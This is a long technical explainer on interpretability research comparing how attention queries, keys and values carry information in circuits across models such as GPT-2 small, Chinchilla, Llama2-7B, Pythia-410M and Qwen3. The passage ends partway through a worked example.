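In the sentence about John and Mary, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. The task, which Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification, is to give the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

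Their explanation involves 26 attention heads. Most of them move information about "John", the name the model should not give, and heads move "Mary" itself only at the last step.

### From the logits back to the name movers

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token and found three heads, in layers 9 and 10, that strongly push the logits towards the right name. On average, these three heads put an attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". Two other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which later work calls copy suppression.

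Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy what they attend to by taking the residual stream at individual names early in the model and running it through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore call the three heads name movers. A name mover that attended to "John" would also raise the logit of "John", so the right answer depends on where the head attends.

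Which name the head reads could depend on its query or on the keys. Wang and colleagues did not patch the keys, arguing that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The causal mask supports this argument. It prevents information about the second "John" from reaching the positions of the first "John" and "Mary", so the keys there can identify the names and their places but not which name will occur again. The query therefore has to determine which name the head reads.

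Wang and colleagues then patched each earlier head's path into the name movers' queries. Patching the path from any one of four heads in layers 7 and 8 caused a large drop in the logit difference. When they patched all four paths together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They call these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

### A name signal and a position signal

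The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by writing which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from donor prompts that matched the recipient prompt on the name, the position, both or neither. The results below are for a recipient whose names run John, Mary, John, with Tom and Anna standing for any two unrelated names.

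| Names in the donor prompt | Name to avoid | Position to avoid | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | same | same | 3.55 |
| Tom, Anna, Tom | unrelated | same | 2.45 |
| Mary, John, Mary | reversed | same | 1.77 |
| Mary, John, John | same | reversed | −0.99 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| John, Mary, Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Both the name and position signals affect the logit difference, but position has the larger effect. Reversing the name alone lowers the difference by 1.78, while reversing the position alone lowers it by 4.54 and makes the model prefer "John". The two effects are nearly additive. If p is +1 for the same position and −1 for the reversed one, and n is +1, 0 or −1 for the same, unrelated or reversed name, then 2.31p + 0.99n predicts the six results with an average error of 7% of the baseline. When both signals are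 reversed, the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it.

The S-inhibition heads in effect write a pointer, which gives the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. Wang and colleagues could not fully specify its format. Donor prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John" left the logit difference at 3.57, so the pointer seems to depend on relative distance rather than absolute position.

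### Where the pointer comes from

The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John" and don't attend to the first one directly. Yet their outputs contain information about where the first one is. Some earlier head must have written that information at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read it.

Wang and colleagues patched paths into the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. The values mattered most, the keys mattered somewhat, and the queries had no significant effect. Two of the heads that feed the values are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John".

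To check that these four heads supply the position, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from donor prompts in which the name first occurred at a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using donor prompts with a different name at the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

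The induction heads need information about "John" at the token they attend to. Path patching into their keys there identified two previous-token heads, and patching into their queries had no significant effect. The circuit therefore uses a different channel at each step:

| From | To | Channel | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token heads | induction heads | keys | which name came just before |
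| duplicate-token and induction heads | S-inhibition heads | values | where "John" first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | name movers | queries | which name and position to avoid |
| name movers | logits | direct effect | "Mary" |

The three heads in layers 3, 7 and 9 that Merullo and colleagues studied form one strand of this circuit.

The values of the S-inhibition heads matter here because they carry the pointer, which affects the answer by changing which name a later head reads. Values in the middle of a model can therefore have a large effect even when heads at the end work by selecting which token to read.

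When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. Their account is still incomplete. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A search for the most damaging sets of heads also found some whose removal had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by up to 3.09 logits.

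If the circuit makes the model avoid whichever name has appeared twice, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

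In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar mechanism in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four options labelled A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token is a letter.

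A model can be better at picking out the text of the right option than at naming its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored it on the text of the options. The large version scored 68% on letters. It was again the only one to beat chance on a made-up test that required no knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given word. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how the model finds the letter of the correct option rather than how it determines which option is correct.

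They first estimated each component's direct effect by multiplying its output at the last token by the unembedding matrix, then subtracting its average contribution to all four letters from its contribution to the right one. On average over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 multilayer perceptrons) made up 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer transferred almost all of the model's performance.

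These include the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right option and copy that letter to the logits. Like a name mover, such a head would copy whichever candidate it attended to, so its query has to select the right one.

Part of that query comes from head 18 in layer 24. Patching this head had a much larger total effect than direct effect. The head moves information from the text of the correct option to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. It plays much the same role as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

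Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys contain. On ordinary MMLU questions, they could reduce a correct letter head's queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without hurting its performance. The reduced queries and keys seemed to encode a place in a list, such as "third item", while the values encoded the letter. On this account, the query combines two conditions, that the token is a label and that it has the right place in the list.

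When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters, place in the list no longer accounted for all of the heads' behaviour. The total effects of single components also tracked their direct effects only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation for this. There is good evidence that the heads select a label, but their queries also contain information that this account does not describe.

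### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Anthropic's QK attributions, published in 2025, are a method for finding which parts of a query match which parts of a key. The method first writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable properties, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. Suppose the reading position contains features f_m with strengths a_m, and the position it reads contains features g_n with strengths b_n. Because the attention score is a product of the two residual-stream vectors, it splits into one term for each pair of features, a_m b_n · f_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_n / √d, plus terms for what the features don't capture. In the Chinchilla example, the split might show a large term that pairs "the third option is correct" at the last token with "third label" at the letter C. Raising every token's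 score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so a large term has to be compared with the terms for competing tokens. The split describes a score the model has already computed, so a researcher still has to change one of the features to find out whether the prediction depends on it.

### Restoring the key in an induction circuit

In indirect object identification and multiple choice, the evidence suggests that queries carry most of the causal information. An induction head also depends on keys that contain information from an earlier layer. If a text contains "Anna Oslo" and "Ben Rome", the key at "Oslo" encodes that "Anna" came before it, so a later "Anna" leads the model to predict "Oslo".

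Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested this in hybrid models, which alternate ordinary attention layers with lower-compute layers that either read only the last few tokens or keep a running memory. The lower-compute layers do most of the key preparation, and the attention layers then do the lookup.

They damaged the step that brings "Anna" to the position of "Oslo" and measured how far the logit of "Oslo" fell relative to that of "Rome". Then they restored one vector inside the next attention layer to its undamaged value. The last three columns of the table show how much of the drop each restoration recovered, in logits.

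| Model | Loss from the damage | Key at "Oslo" | Value at "Oslo" | Query at the last "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer test model | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Four-layer test model | 6.49 | 6.37 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 79-million-parameter hybrid | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 318-million-parameter hybrid | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Restoring the key recovered nearly everything in four of the five models. In the 318-million-parameter hybrid it recovered 83%, which is the combined gain from two attention layers (1.33 and 0.51). As a control, Cheng and colleagues restored a key at an unrelated position, which didn't help.

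The contrast between key and value is informative because the damage was at the position that supplies both. Any change it made to the value had almost no effect on the answer. The zeros for the query are much less informative. The damage at "Oslo" left the query at the later "Anna" intact, and restoring an intact query changes nothing, so the zeros do not show that queries are unimportant in induction.

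Another of their experiments shows that the query matters as much as the key. Cheng and colleagues took a small model that could look up only exact repetitions and taught it to match words by category. After training, it could see "pleasant" and retrieve the label that the prompt had attached to "wonderful". They changed nothing but the input vectors of 16 adjectives and kept all the other weights fixed. They then patched activations from the trained model into the original one:

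| Patched from the trained model | Accuracy on category matching |
|---|---|
| nothing | 36.1% |
| values at the source | 36.1% |
| keys at the source | 50.6% |
| query | 62.0% |
| query and keys | 100.0% |

The values contributed nothing. Patching only the query or only the keys was not enough, because a new query has to match keys that represent words in the same way. A study that patched only one of them would have underestimated how much the match matters.

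Matching by category is less reliable when several words in a prompt belong to the same category but have different labels. When Cheng and colleagues added such competing words, the model became worse at finding even an exact match. Replacing the competing words' keys with keys for words from other categories restored its performance, and inserting competing keys into an easy prompt caused the failure. Swapping the values neither restored performance nor caused the failure.

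Sometimes the token just before the answer can't distinguish the candidates. In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", it is "chose" both times, so the keys must also contain the earlier name. In a small model built to test this, Cheng and colleagues cut the connection that brings the name to the source position. The model then mostly picked a wrong source from the right category. Restoring the keys corrected this, but restoring the values did not.

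However, a correct answer alone doesn't prove that a model uses this route, because a layer with a running memory can store the pair "Anna Oslo" and retrieve it later without preparing a key for an attention layer. Cheng and colleagues varied the strength of this memory in a small model. With a weak memory, recall was 93.0% and depended on the prepared key. With a strong memory, recall was 97.7%, and patching the preparation step had no effect, but patching the memory's output at the query had a very large effect.

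Cheng and colleagues also studied questions that need two lookups, such as going from "Anna" to "Oslo" and then from "Oslo" to "Norway". The result of the first lookup has to become the query for the second. Patching the residual stream at the query position between the two lookups redirected the final answer, while patching it at the positions of the first pair did not. This worked only in models that they had trained on the intermediate answer as well as the final one. Those models chose the right one of two candidates in 98.0% of new chains. Models with two lookup stages but no such training stayed near 50%, so having the heads for two lookups was not enough for a model to learn to use the first result as the second query.

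### Pointers to places in an image

In their task with shapes and letters, Gandikota and colleagues also followed a pointer from where the model forms it to where the model uses it. At the shape word (say, "star"), what they call binding heads find the right panel. Relay heads carry the panel's location to the colon just before the answer, and gaze heads then read the letter from the image.

Patching the donor's whole residual stream into the recipient at the colon token shows how the stream's contents change across layers. Up to layer 20, the patch left the recipient's answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, the recipient mostly named the letter in its own image in the same position as the donor's panel, so the patch had transferred a location. From layer 30 onwards, it named the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases, so the patch had transferred the answer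 itself.

The relay heads carry the pointer through their values. To confirm this, Gandikota and colleagues first patched the binding heads so that the word "star" held a pointer to the donor's panel. Then, in an otherwise untouched recipient run, they replaced only the relay heads' values at "star" with those from the patched run. The model named the letter at the donor's panel in 89.0% of cases. When they left the binding heads patched but gave the relay heads the original values, the model gave its original answer in 99.8% of cases.

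Once the pointer reaches the colon, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 of a 36-layer model use it in their queries. Replacing only these heads' queries with the donor's made the recipient name the letter at the donor's panel in 74.0% of cases. The same patch on random heads from the same layers never did.

To test whether the pointer has to pass through these queries, Gandikota and colleagues patched the binding heads again but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The recipient kept its own answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the patched pointer still determined the answer in 86.5% of cases.

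This is strong evidence that the pointer acts through the gaze heads' queries, but it doesn't completely rule out other routes. With their queries held at the original values, the gaze heads still read the original panel and keep raising the original letter, which could outweigh a weaker signal from elsewhere. The tokens between the shape word and the colon provide another route, because they also read the letter. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the gaze heads from reading the image at all, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers stayed correct.

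The gaze heads' image values matter too, unlike those of the binding heads. When the gaze heads kept their original queries but read the donor's image values, the recipient named the donor's letter at the recipient's own panel in 93.7% of cases. Patching the queries therefore changes only which panel the answer comes from, and patching the values changes only the letters in the panels.

Key patches also work on questions with several right answers. To list the letters inside every heart, the model has to keep track of its place in the strip. After it writes a letter, the binding heads find the panel that the letter came from. Gandikota and colleagues gave these heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, as if it had already reached the later panel, but never did so when random heads were used. In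 a related test, intervening on a larger set of 32 heads moved the model's place in the list, and holding the gaze heads' queries at their original values cancelled the effect in 99.8% of cases.

The division of labour also holds for other questions. Without a new search for heads, patching the queries of the same gaze heads moved the answer to the donor's panel in 92.1% of cases when the question named a colour and 92.0% when it named a drawn object such as a cat. The range of content these heads can carry is narrower. When the panels contained three-letter words and the model had to write the whole word, patching the donor's image values into the gaze heads produced the donor's word in only 1.4% of cases. Selecting a place seems to use much the same heads across these tasks, while reading what is there depends more on the kind of content.

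### Selecting the next step in a looped model

Wu and colleagues studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Because the weights are identical on every pass, any difference in what two passes do must come from the state that enters them.

Two small linear maps, trained to alter the state just before one extra pass, control what that pass does in the graph walks. One map makes the model advance by one step and the other by two, with accuracies of 99.6% and 98.2% on new graphs. Each map acts on every token separately, so it can't look up a link in the graph, and the unchanged attention layers still have to do that.

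When Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns between different graphs, they changed which node's link the model read. In a second experiment, they kept the graph the same and changed only the number of steps. They ran the model once with the one-step map and once with the two-step map, then swapped the second layer's attention patterns between the runs while keeping each run's own values.

| Recipient run | Answer that the donor's pattern should produce | Without the patch | With the patch |
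|---|---|---|---|
| one step | two steps ahead | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| two steps | one step ahead | 0.5% | 78.5% |

The attention patterns therefore do much to determine whether the model takes one step or two. The patch still fails in a fifth to a third of cases. Based on related patches between altered and unaltered runs, Wu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the state also affect whether a patched pattern works.

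Another test replaces the queries, whose effect a pattern patch can't separate from that of the keys. Wu and colleagues replaced queries until the model made errors, then restored the outputs of selected heads. This repaired 74.0% of the errors in the graph models and all 249 in the language model Ouro. Restoring comparison heads instead repaired 0.5% of the errors in the graph models and none in Ouro, so the replaced queries had caused the errors mainly through the selected heads.

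The figures for the graph models come from favourable cases. Wu and colleagues chose three models because their intermediate predictions sometimes advanced by one node per pass and sometimes by two. For the patches between different graphs, they also kept only examples in which the model's intermediate predictions were correct before patching. The Ouro results include all 256 pairs, so the second restriction doesn't apply to them.

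The maps also seem to select among steps the model has already learned. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether training rewarded each step or just the final answer. The two-step map reached 50.5% accuracy in models trained on the final answer, but only 13.2% in models trained step by step. The one-step map did better in the models trained step by step, reaching 100% compared with 66.5% in those trained on the final answer.

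### Candidates that are already in the context

In all five tasks, the prompt contains every candidate answer (the two names, the four letters, the cities, the letters in the panels, or the links of the graph), and the model has to select one. A head that copies whatever it attends to can give any of these answers, so changing what it attends to is enough to change the output.

The causal mask helps explain why the selection so often depends on queries. In every task except perhaps the graph walks, where the order depends on the format, a candidate comes before the information that makes it right or wrong. "Mary" comes before the second "John", each letter before the option it labels, "Oslo" before the later "Anna", and the image before the question. The value at a candidate can encode what the candidate is, but not whether a later part of the prompt will make it the answer. The model has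 to compute that at a later token and then attend back to the candidate.

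## Values: when the content read carries the information

Two prompts can also differ in the information at a token that a head attends to in both. The difference then reaches the head's output mainly through the token's value. This happens in two of the circuits described above, in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and the relay heads of Qwen3-VL, where later heads used the information to choose where to attend. In other cases, the information contributes to the prediction without any later head obviously using it this way, and several studies of such cases have compared values with the other channels.

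### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer usually gives a common word such as "poor" one token, but an experimenter can split it into two, "po" and "or", so that the model has to work out at "or" that the word is "poor". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They measured how well the model had rebuilt the word by taking the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream for the same word as a single token. This similarity tracks behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top next token matched its prediction for the whole word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

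Their main experiment uses pairs of words that share their second piece, such as "po|or", which the model rebuilds well, and "err|or", which it rebuilds badly. They patched activations from the first word into the second at the shared piece and measured how far the late residual stream moved towards "poor". Patching there had no effect before layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, the largest effect of any single component. The same patch from an unrelated word closed 8%.

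When each channel was patched separately, the values at the first piece carried almost all of the effect. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns reportedly had a negligible effect, but no figures are given.

The experiment's design explains part of this result. Both words end in "or", so the query at that position is nearly the same in the two runs, and patching it changes little. The input also has only three tokens (a beginning-of-text marker and the two pieces of the word), so the heads can attend to few positions. The result for the keys is more informative, because "Po" and "err" have different keys. This difference could have changed how much weight the heads put on the first piece, but apparently it had little effect.

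A second set of pairs tests the query better because the words share their first piece, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". The value at that piece is therefore identical, while the query at the second piece can differ. The output of layer 1 attention was nearly the same within a pair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Patching it closed only 1% of the gap. The heads seem to write nearly the same output for "fo" whatever comes after it.

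The outputs of the three most important heads only weakly resemble the whole word. Their cosine similarity with its embedding was 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The layer's multilayer perceptron then combines the heads' signal with the second piece. In pairs that share a first piece, patching the perceptron's output closed 53% of the gap. The values therefore carry the identity of the first piece to where the perceptron can use it.

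Any attention layer moves some information from the previous token, so Busigin and Pinter also ran the patch on pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of input, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences.

### Counting symbols

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* studies Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, on prompts where the information is spread over 200 tokens. Each of these tokens is either B or C, and they are followed by 50 copies of A and a cue for an answer. The experiment compares prompts with 50 Bs to prompts with 150 and measures the change in the logit difference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct.

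A search found small sets of heads whose outputs at the last token carry this change. Zeroing these sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the change, depending on the order of the symbols, while zeroing random heads from the same layers removed at most 7%. In representative heads from each set, one patch then replaced only the attention pattern, and another replaced only the content that the head writes. The patches are scored like the normalised recovery, except that overshooting lowers the score.

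| Order of the symbols | Total change in logit difference | Heads patched | Pattern only | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| alternating, then the surplus | 1.66 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| random | 3.18 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| all Cs first | 1.97 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Content had the larger effect in three of the four orders. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the 200 symbols, and every B has the value v_B and every C the value v_C. Its weighted sum of values with 50 Bs and with 150 Bs is then

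z = 0.25 v_B + 0.75 v_C

z = 0.75 v_B + 0.25 v_C

The attention pattern is the same both times, so only a value patch would transfer the information. The heads for the alternating and random orders may work roughly like this, since they attend broadly over the symbols.

This case also shows why adding up attention by token type can mislead. The even head gives the Bs 25% of its attention in the first prompt and 75% in the second only because the second has more Bs. In the order with all Bs first, the head's attention to Bs minus its attention to Cs rose by 0.42 between the two conditions. Part or all of that rise could come from the larger number of Bs rather than from a change in where the head reads.

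When all the Cs came first, the pattern patch had a slightly larger effect than the content patch. The heads shifted their attention among the Cs, and each patch recovered much of the change. The two scores add up to 1.33, so they are not shares of a single effect. When all the Bs came first, the content patch had a clear advantage, but this result comes from a single head and a total change of only 0.24 logits.

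### Patching stored keys and values together

An experimenter can replace an earlier token's stored key and value for one later token without changing the earlier token's residual stream. Replacing both together tests what information passes between the tokens, but it cannot show which of the two vectors carries it.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used such a patch on small transformers that they trained to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D. For example, 45 in base 7 is 63, so the answer is 3 for position 0 and 6 for position 1. In general, the answer is

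⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

which suggests that the model might first compute B^D, then the quotient N / B^D, and pass the quotient on to the output. Linear readouts supported this idea. From the residual stream at the token for D, which comes after N and B in the prompt, they could predict the quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96).

Darade and Thorat tested whether the output positions use the quotient by replacing, in every layer, the key and value that those positions read from the D token. The donor prompt differed from the recipient in only one of the three inputs and always had a different answer.

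| What differs in the donor | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route from the D token carries the requested position, even though the residual stream it starts from also contains information about N and B. If the output had relied on a quotient from the D token, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer. Consistent with this, a search for a sparse set of attention routes found mostly separate paths from N, B and D to the output. These paths were enough for 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the full model.

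A weak signal about N could still pass along the route if the direct paths from N outweigh it. The patch also doesn't show how the output positions receive D. The value at the D token may contain the digit position, which another component then uses, or the key may depend on D and change how much attention the token gets, leaving more or less for the tokens of N and B. Only patching keys and values separately could distinguish these two explanations.

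The effect also builds up over several layers. Replacing the key and value in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in an average of 67.6% of cases across three training runs, with a range of 42.7% to 81.1%.

### Separating stored keys from stored values

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) made this separation in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model. They asked it to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they increased the activation of one neuron in the layer 29 multilayer perceptron, at the last position before the number, the answer changed to 15.

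Both answers begin with the token "1". Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that token, so the two runs had the same text and the same weights when they chose the second digit. The only trace of the edit was in the keys and values that layers 30 to 35 had stored at the earlier position. (Layer 29 had already computed its own keys and values before the edit took effect.)

They measured the logit of "7" minus the logit of "5". It was 0.390 in the ordinary run and −0.030 in the edited run, a difference of 0.420. Swapping all the affected keys and values between the runs reproduced the other run's prediction exactly, as it should. They then swapped the entries of two layers at a time, and layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect:

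| Swapped in layers 32 and 33 | Share of the 0.420 difference |
|---|---|
| keys and values | about 68% |
| values only | about 54% |
| keys only | about 14% |

The values therefore accounted for 79–80% of the joint effect. This fell just short of the threshold Huang and Liu had set in advance, which was to call the values dominant only if their share reached 80% in both directions of the swap.

The two channels interact little here, since their separate effects add up to roughly the joint effect. The values may still have done more than pass content forward, because a changed value in layer 32 can alter the query in layer 33. Huang and Liu point out that, for this reason, patching keys and values across several layers does not cleanly separate routing from content.

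Counting changed answers would have been misleading. Putting the ordinary keys and values of layers 32 and 33 into the edited run restored the answer 17, while putting the edited ones into the ordinary run did not produce 15. Both swaps moved the logit difference by about 0.29, but only the first changed the answer, because the edited run started only 0.03 from a tie and the ordinary run started 0.39 from one.

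### From values to individual heads

Huang and Liu next looked for the heads that read these values. They restored the ordinary values in layers 32 and 33 of the edited run, saved the resulting head outputs in layer 33, and inserted those outputs into the edited run one group at a time. Inserting the output of head 26 raised the logit difference by 0.153, about 82% of the effect of all 32 heads in the layer. This increase is only 36% of the original difference of 0.420, because other layers and the keys also contribute.

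The other 31 heads together raised it by 0.034, just enough to bring back 17 as well. A restored answer therefore doesn't single out head 26, although the size of head 26's effect does. The control for this result is weak. Replacing head 0's output had almost no effect, but that output had changed only 4.4% as much as head 26's.

Head 26's advantage also depends on computation after layer 33. Its output and the combined output of the other heads changed by almost the same amount, and their immediate contributions to the logit difference were nearly equal (0.022 and 0.023). By the end of the model, head 26's effect was 4.5 times as large as that of the other heads combined. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two multilayer perceptrons fixed, the gap between the two effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.002. Head 26's output apparently contained something that these multilayer perceptrons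 amplified.

In Llama2-7B, the heads that carry the first piece of a word depend on each other. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. All three together closed 39%, well above the 24% obtained by adding those two results. Ranking heads individually would therefore have underestimated this group. The whole layer closed 53%, with the remaining heads making up the difference in small contributions.

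The number of heads that matter can depend on the layout of the prompt, even when the task stays the same. In Pythia-410M, one head in layer 10 accounted for about 90% of the count effect when all the Bs came first. When all the Cs came first, twelve heads accounted for only 65.5%. Heads selected for one order also transferred unevenly to others. With eight heads per set, the score for patching their outputs ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative score means the patch left the output further from its target than no patch.

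### Other prompts and other models

Each of the three comparisons of separate channels used a single model. The studies repeated parts of their work in other models, but those tests don't distinguish values from keys or patterns.

Busigin and Pinter tested the most models, twelve from eight families. In every one, information from the first piece reached the last piece through attention, and a nearby multilayer perceptron combined the two. They showed this by patching the whole residual stream at the first piece, which changes its key as well as its value.

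The layers involved also differ between models. In the six models with rotary position encoding, patching the residual stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 1, 2 or 3. The five models that learn a separate vector for each position did not reach 80% until layers 5 to 10. Patching at layer 1 closed 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J-6B but only 2.3% in GPT-2 XL. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that rotary encoding makes it easier for an early head to find the previous token. Values can dominate at the very start of a model, as in Llama2-7B, but the same step may take place later in models with learned positions.

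Longer words take more steps because, in words of three to five pieces, the middle pieces pass on information about the first one. Damaging all the middle pieces together lowered the similarity at the last piece by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. It is unknown which channel carries the information at each step. The method also requires words that have a single token of their own, so it cannot cover rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits.

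The heads from the counting task have some influence on ordinary text. Pythia-410M was given sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other with 77.2% accuracy. Zeroing eight heads selected only on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The search for heads also worked in smaller and larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B-Base. However, pattern and content were patched separately only in representative heads in Pythia-410M, on symbol prompts. The test on reports also cannot rule out that the heads help produce the answer "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the evidence.

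The number task provides the narrowest evidence. Huang and Liu chose their prompt because it was the only one on which the edit had changed the answer. Its two leading candidates, 17 and 15, were 0.39 apart in log odds, against a median of 19.8 across their eighteen prompts. On a new wording, the edit lowered the logit difference from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. Head 26's effect there was still about 64% of its layer's effect and 28% of the edit's.

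Huang and Liu also wrote twelve new wordings, but only one met their conditions, mainly because the model often chose a number other than 17. On that wording, head 26 again lost most of its advantage when they held the late multilayer perceptrons fixed. They did not compare keys and values on it, so the figures of 54% and 14% come from one neuron edit on one prompt.

### Vectors added to the residual stream

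Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. A steering vector changes a general tendency, such as how readily the model refuses requests, and a task vector makes it perform a task without examples in the prompt. These vectors also seem to act largely through the OV circuits of later heads, although the evidence is less direct than the evidence from patching values.

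In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors by gradient descent, mainly for Llama3.1-8B. Their seven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving a word's opposite and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Adding one trained vector to the last token at a middle layer gave 83.5% average accuracy. Two earlier methods, which extract the vector from the model's own activations on worked examples, reached about 37–38%.

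Suppose the added vector is θ and the last position gives itself the attention weight α. If the pattern stays the same, and normalisation is ignored, the value route adds

α W_O W_V θ

to a later head's output. To test this route, Yang and colleagues computed W_O W_V θ for every later head, added up the results and scaled the sum to the length of θ. They then injected this sum in place of θ, and added θ itself back only at the final layer, to preserve its direct effect on the output. The substitute recovered much of the gain in accuracy. A similar substitute built from the multilayer perceptrons recovered much less.

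Yang and colleagues used gradients to select the 10% of later heads that seemed most important for the right answer when the vector was present. Zeroing these heads reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random ones. The selected heads also attended more to the last few tokens, and less to the first token, than random heads did. This is consistent with the vector acting through values, because a head can only read the vector's content if it attends to the position where the vector was added.

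Yang and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the added vector to the change it causes in the final layer. A vector they built from this map worked about as well as the trained one at most layers. This result is also expected if the vector's effect passes mainly through values, because a head's output is linear in its values when the attention pattern does not change.

None of these tests holds the attention patterns fixed. The added vector also changes the query and key at the last position, and the substitute vector can do the same. The sum shows that the output of the OV circuits is useful to the model, but it gives every head the same weight. It also doesn't show how much of the original effect would remain without changes in attention. A direct test would add θ while keeping every later attention pattern as it was in the run without θ.

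*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a reason for that test. It examines directions in the residual stream that training selected for their effect on the output when patched. At most places inside the network, patching such a direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, and the extra effect came mostly through attention weights. Yang and colleagues also trained their vectors, in their case to make the right answer more probable, so some of those vectors' effect may come from changed attention patterns.

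## Why value patches often show the larger effect

Values carried most of the effect in the word-piece and counting experiments but almost none in induction heads or graph walks, so the advantage of value patches can't be a general property of attention heads. Much of it seems to depend on how the two prompts differ. The softmax and the limits of what an attention pattern can express also contribute, but they favour values only under certain conditions.

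### Prompts built from one template

Researchers usually build the donor and recipient prompts from one template, so that tokens line up and only a word or two differs. If the word that matters stays in the same position, a head can attend to that position in both runs. The two attention patterns are then nearly equal, so patching the pattern has little effect.

Take this recipient prompt, for which the right answer is "Oslo":

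- "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome. Anna chose"

Two donor prompts state the same pair of opposite facts, and both have the answer "Rome":

- Cities swapped: "Anna chose Rome and Ben chose Oslo. Anna chose"
- Names swapped: "Ben chose Oslo and Anna chose Rome. Anna chose"

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on Anna's city and 0.1 on Ben's. Suppose also that each value encodes only the city, and that a "Rome" value adds 1 to the logit difference (Rome minus Oslo) while an "Oslo" value subtracts 1. The head contributes −0.8 in the recipient run and +0.8 in either donor run.

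| Donor | Donor's weights on first and second city | After pattern patch | After value patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities swapped | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
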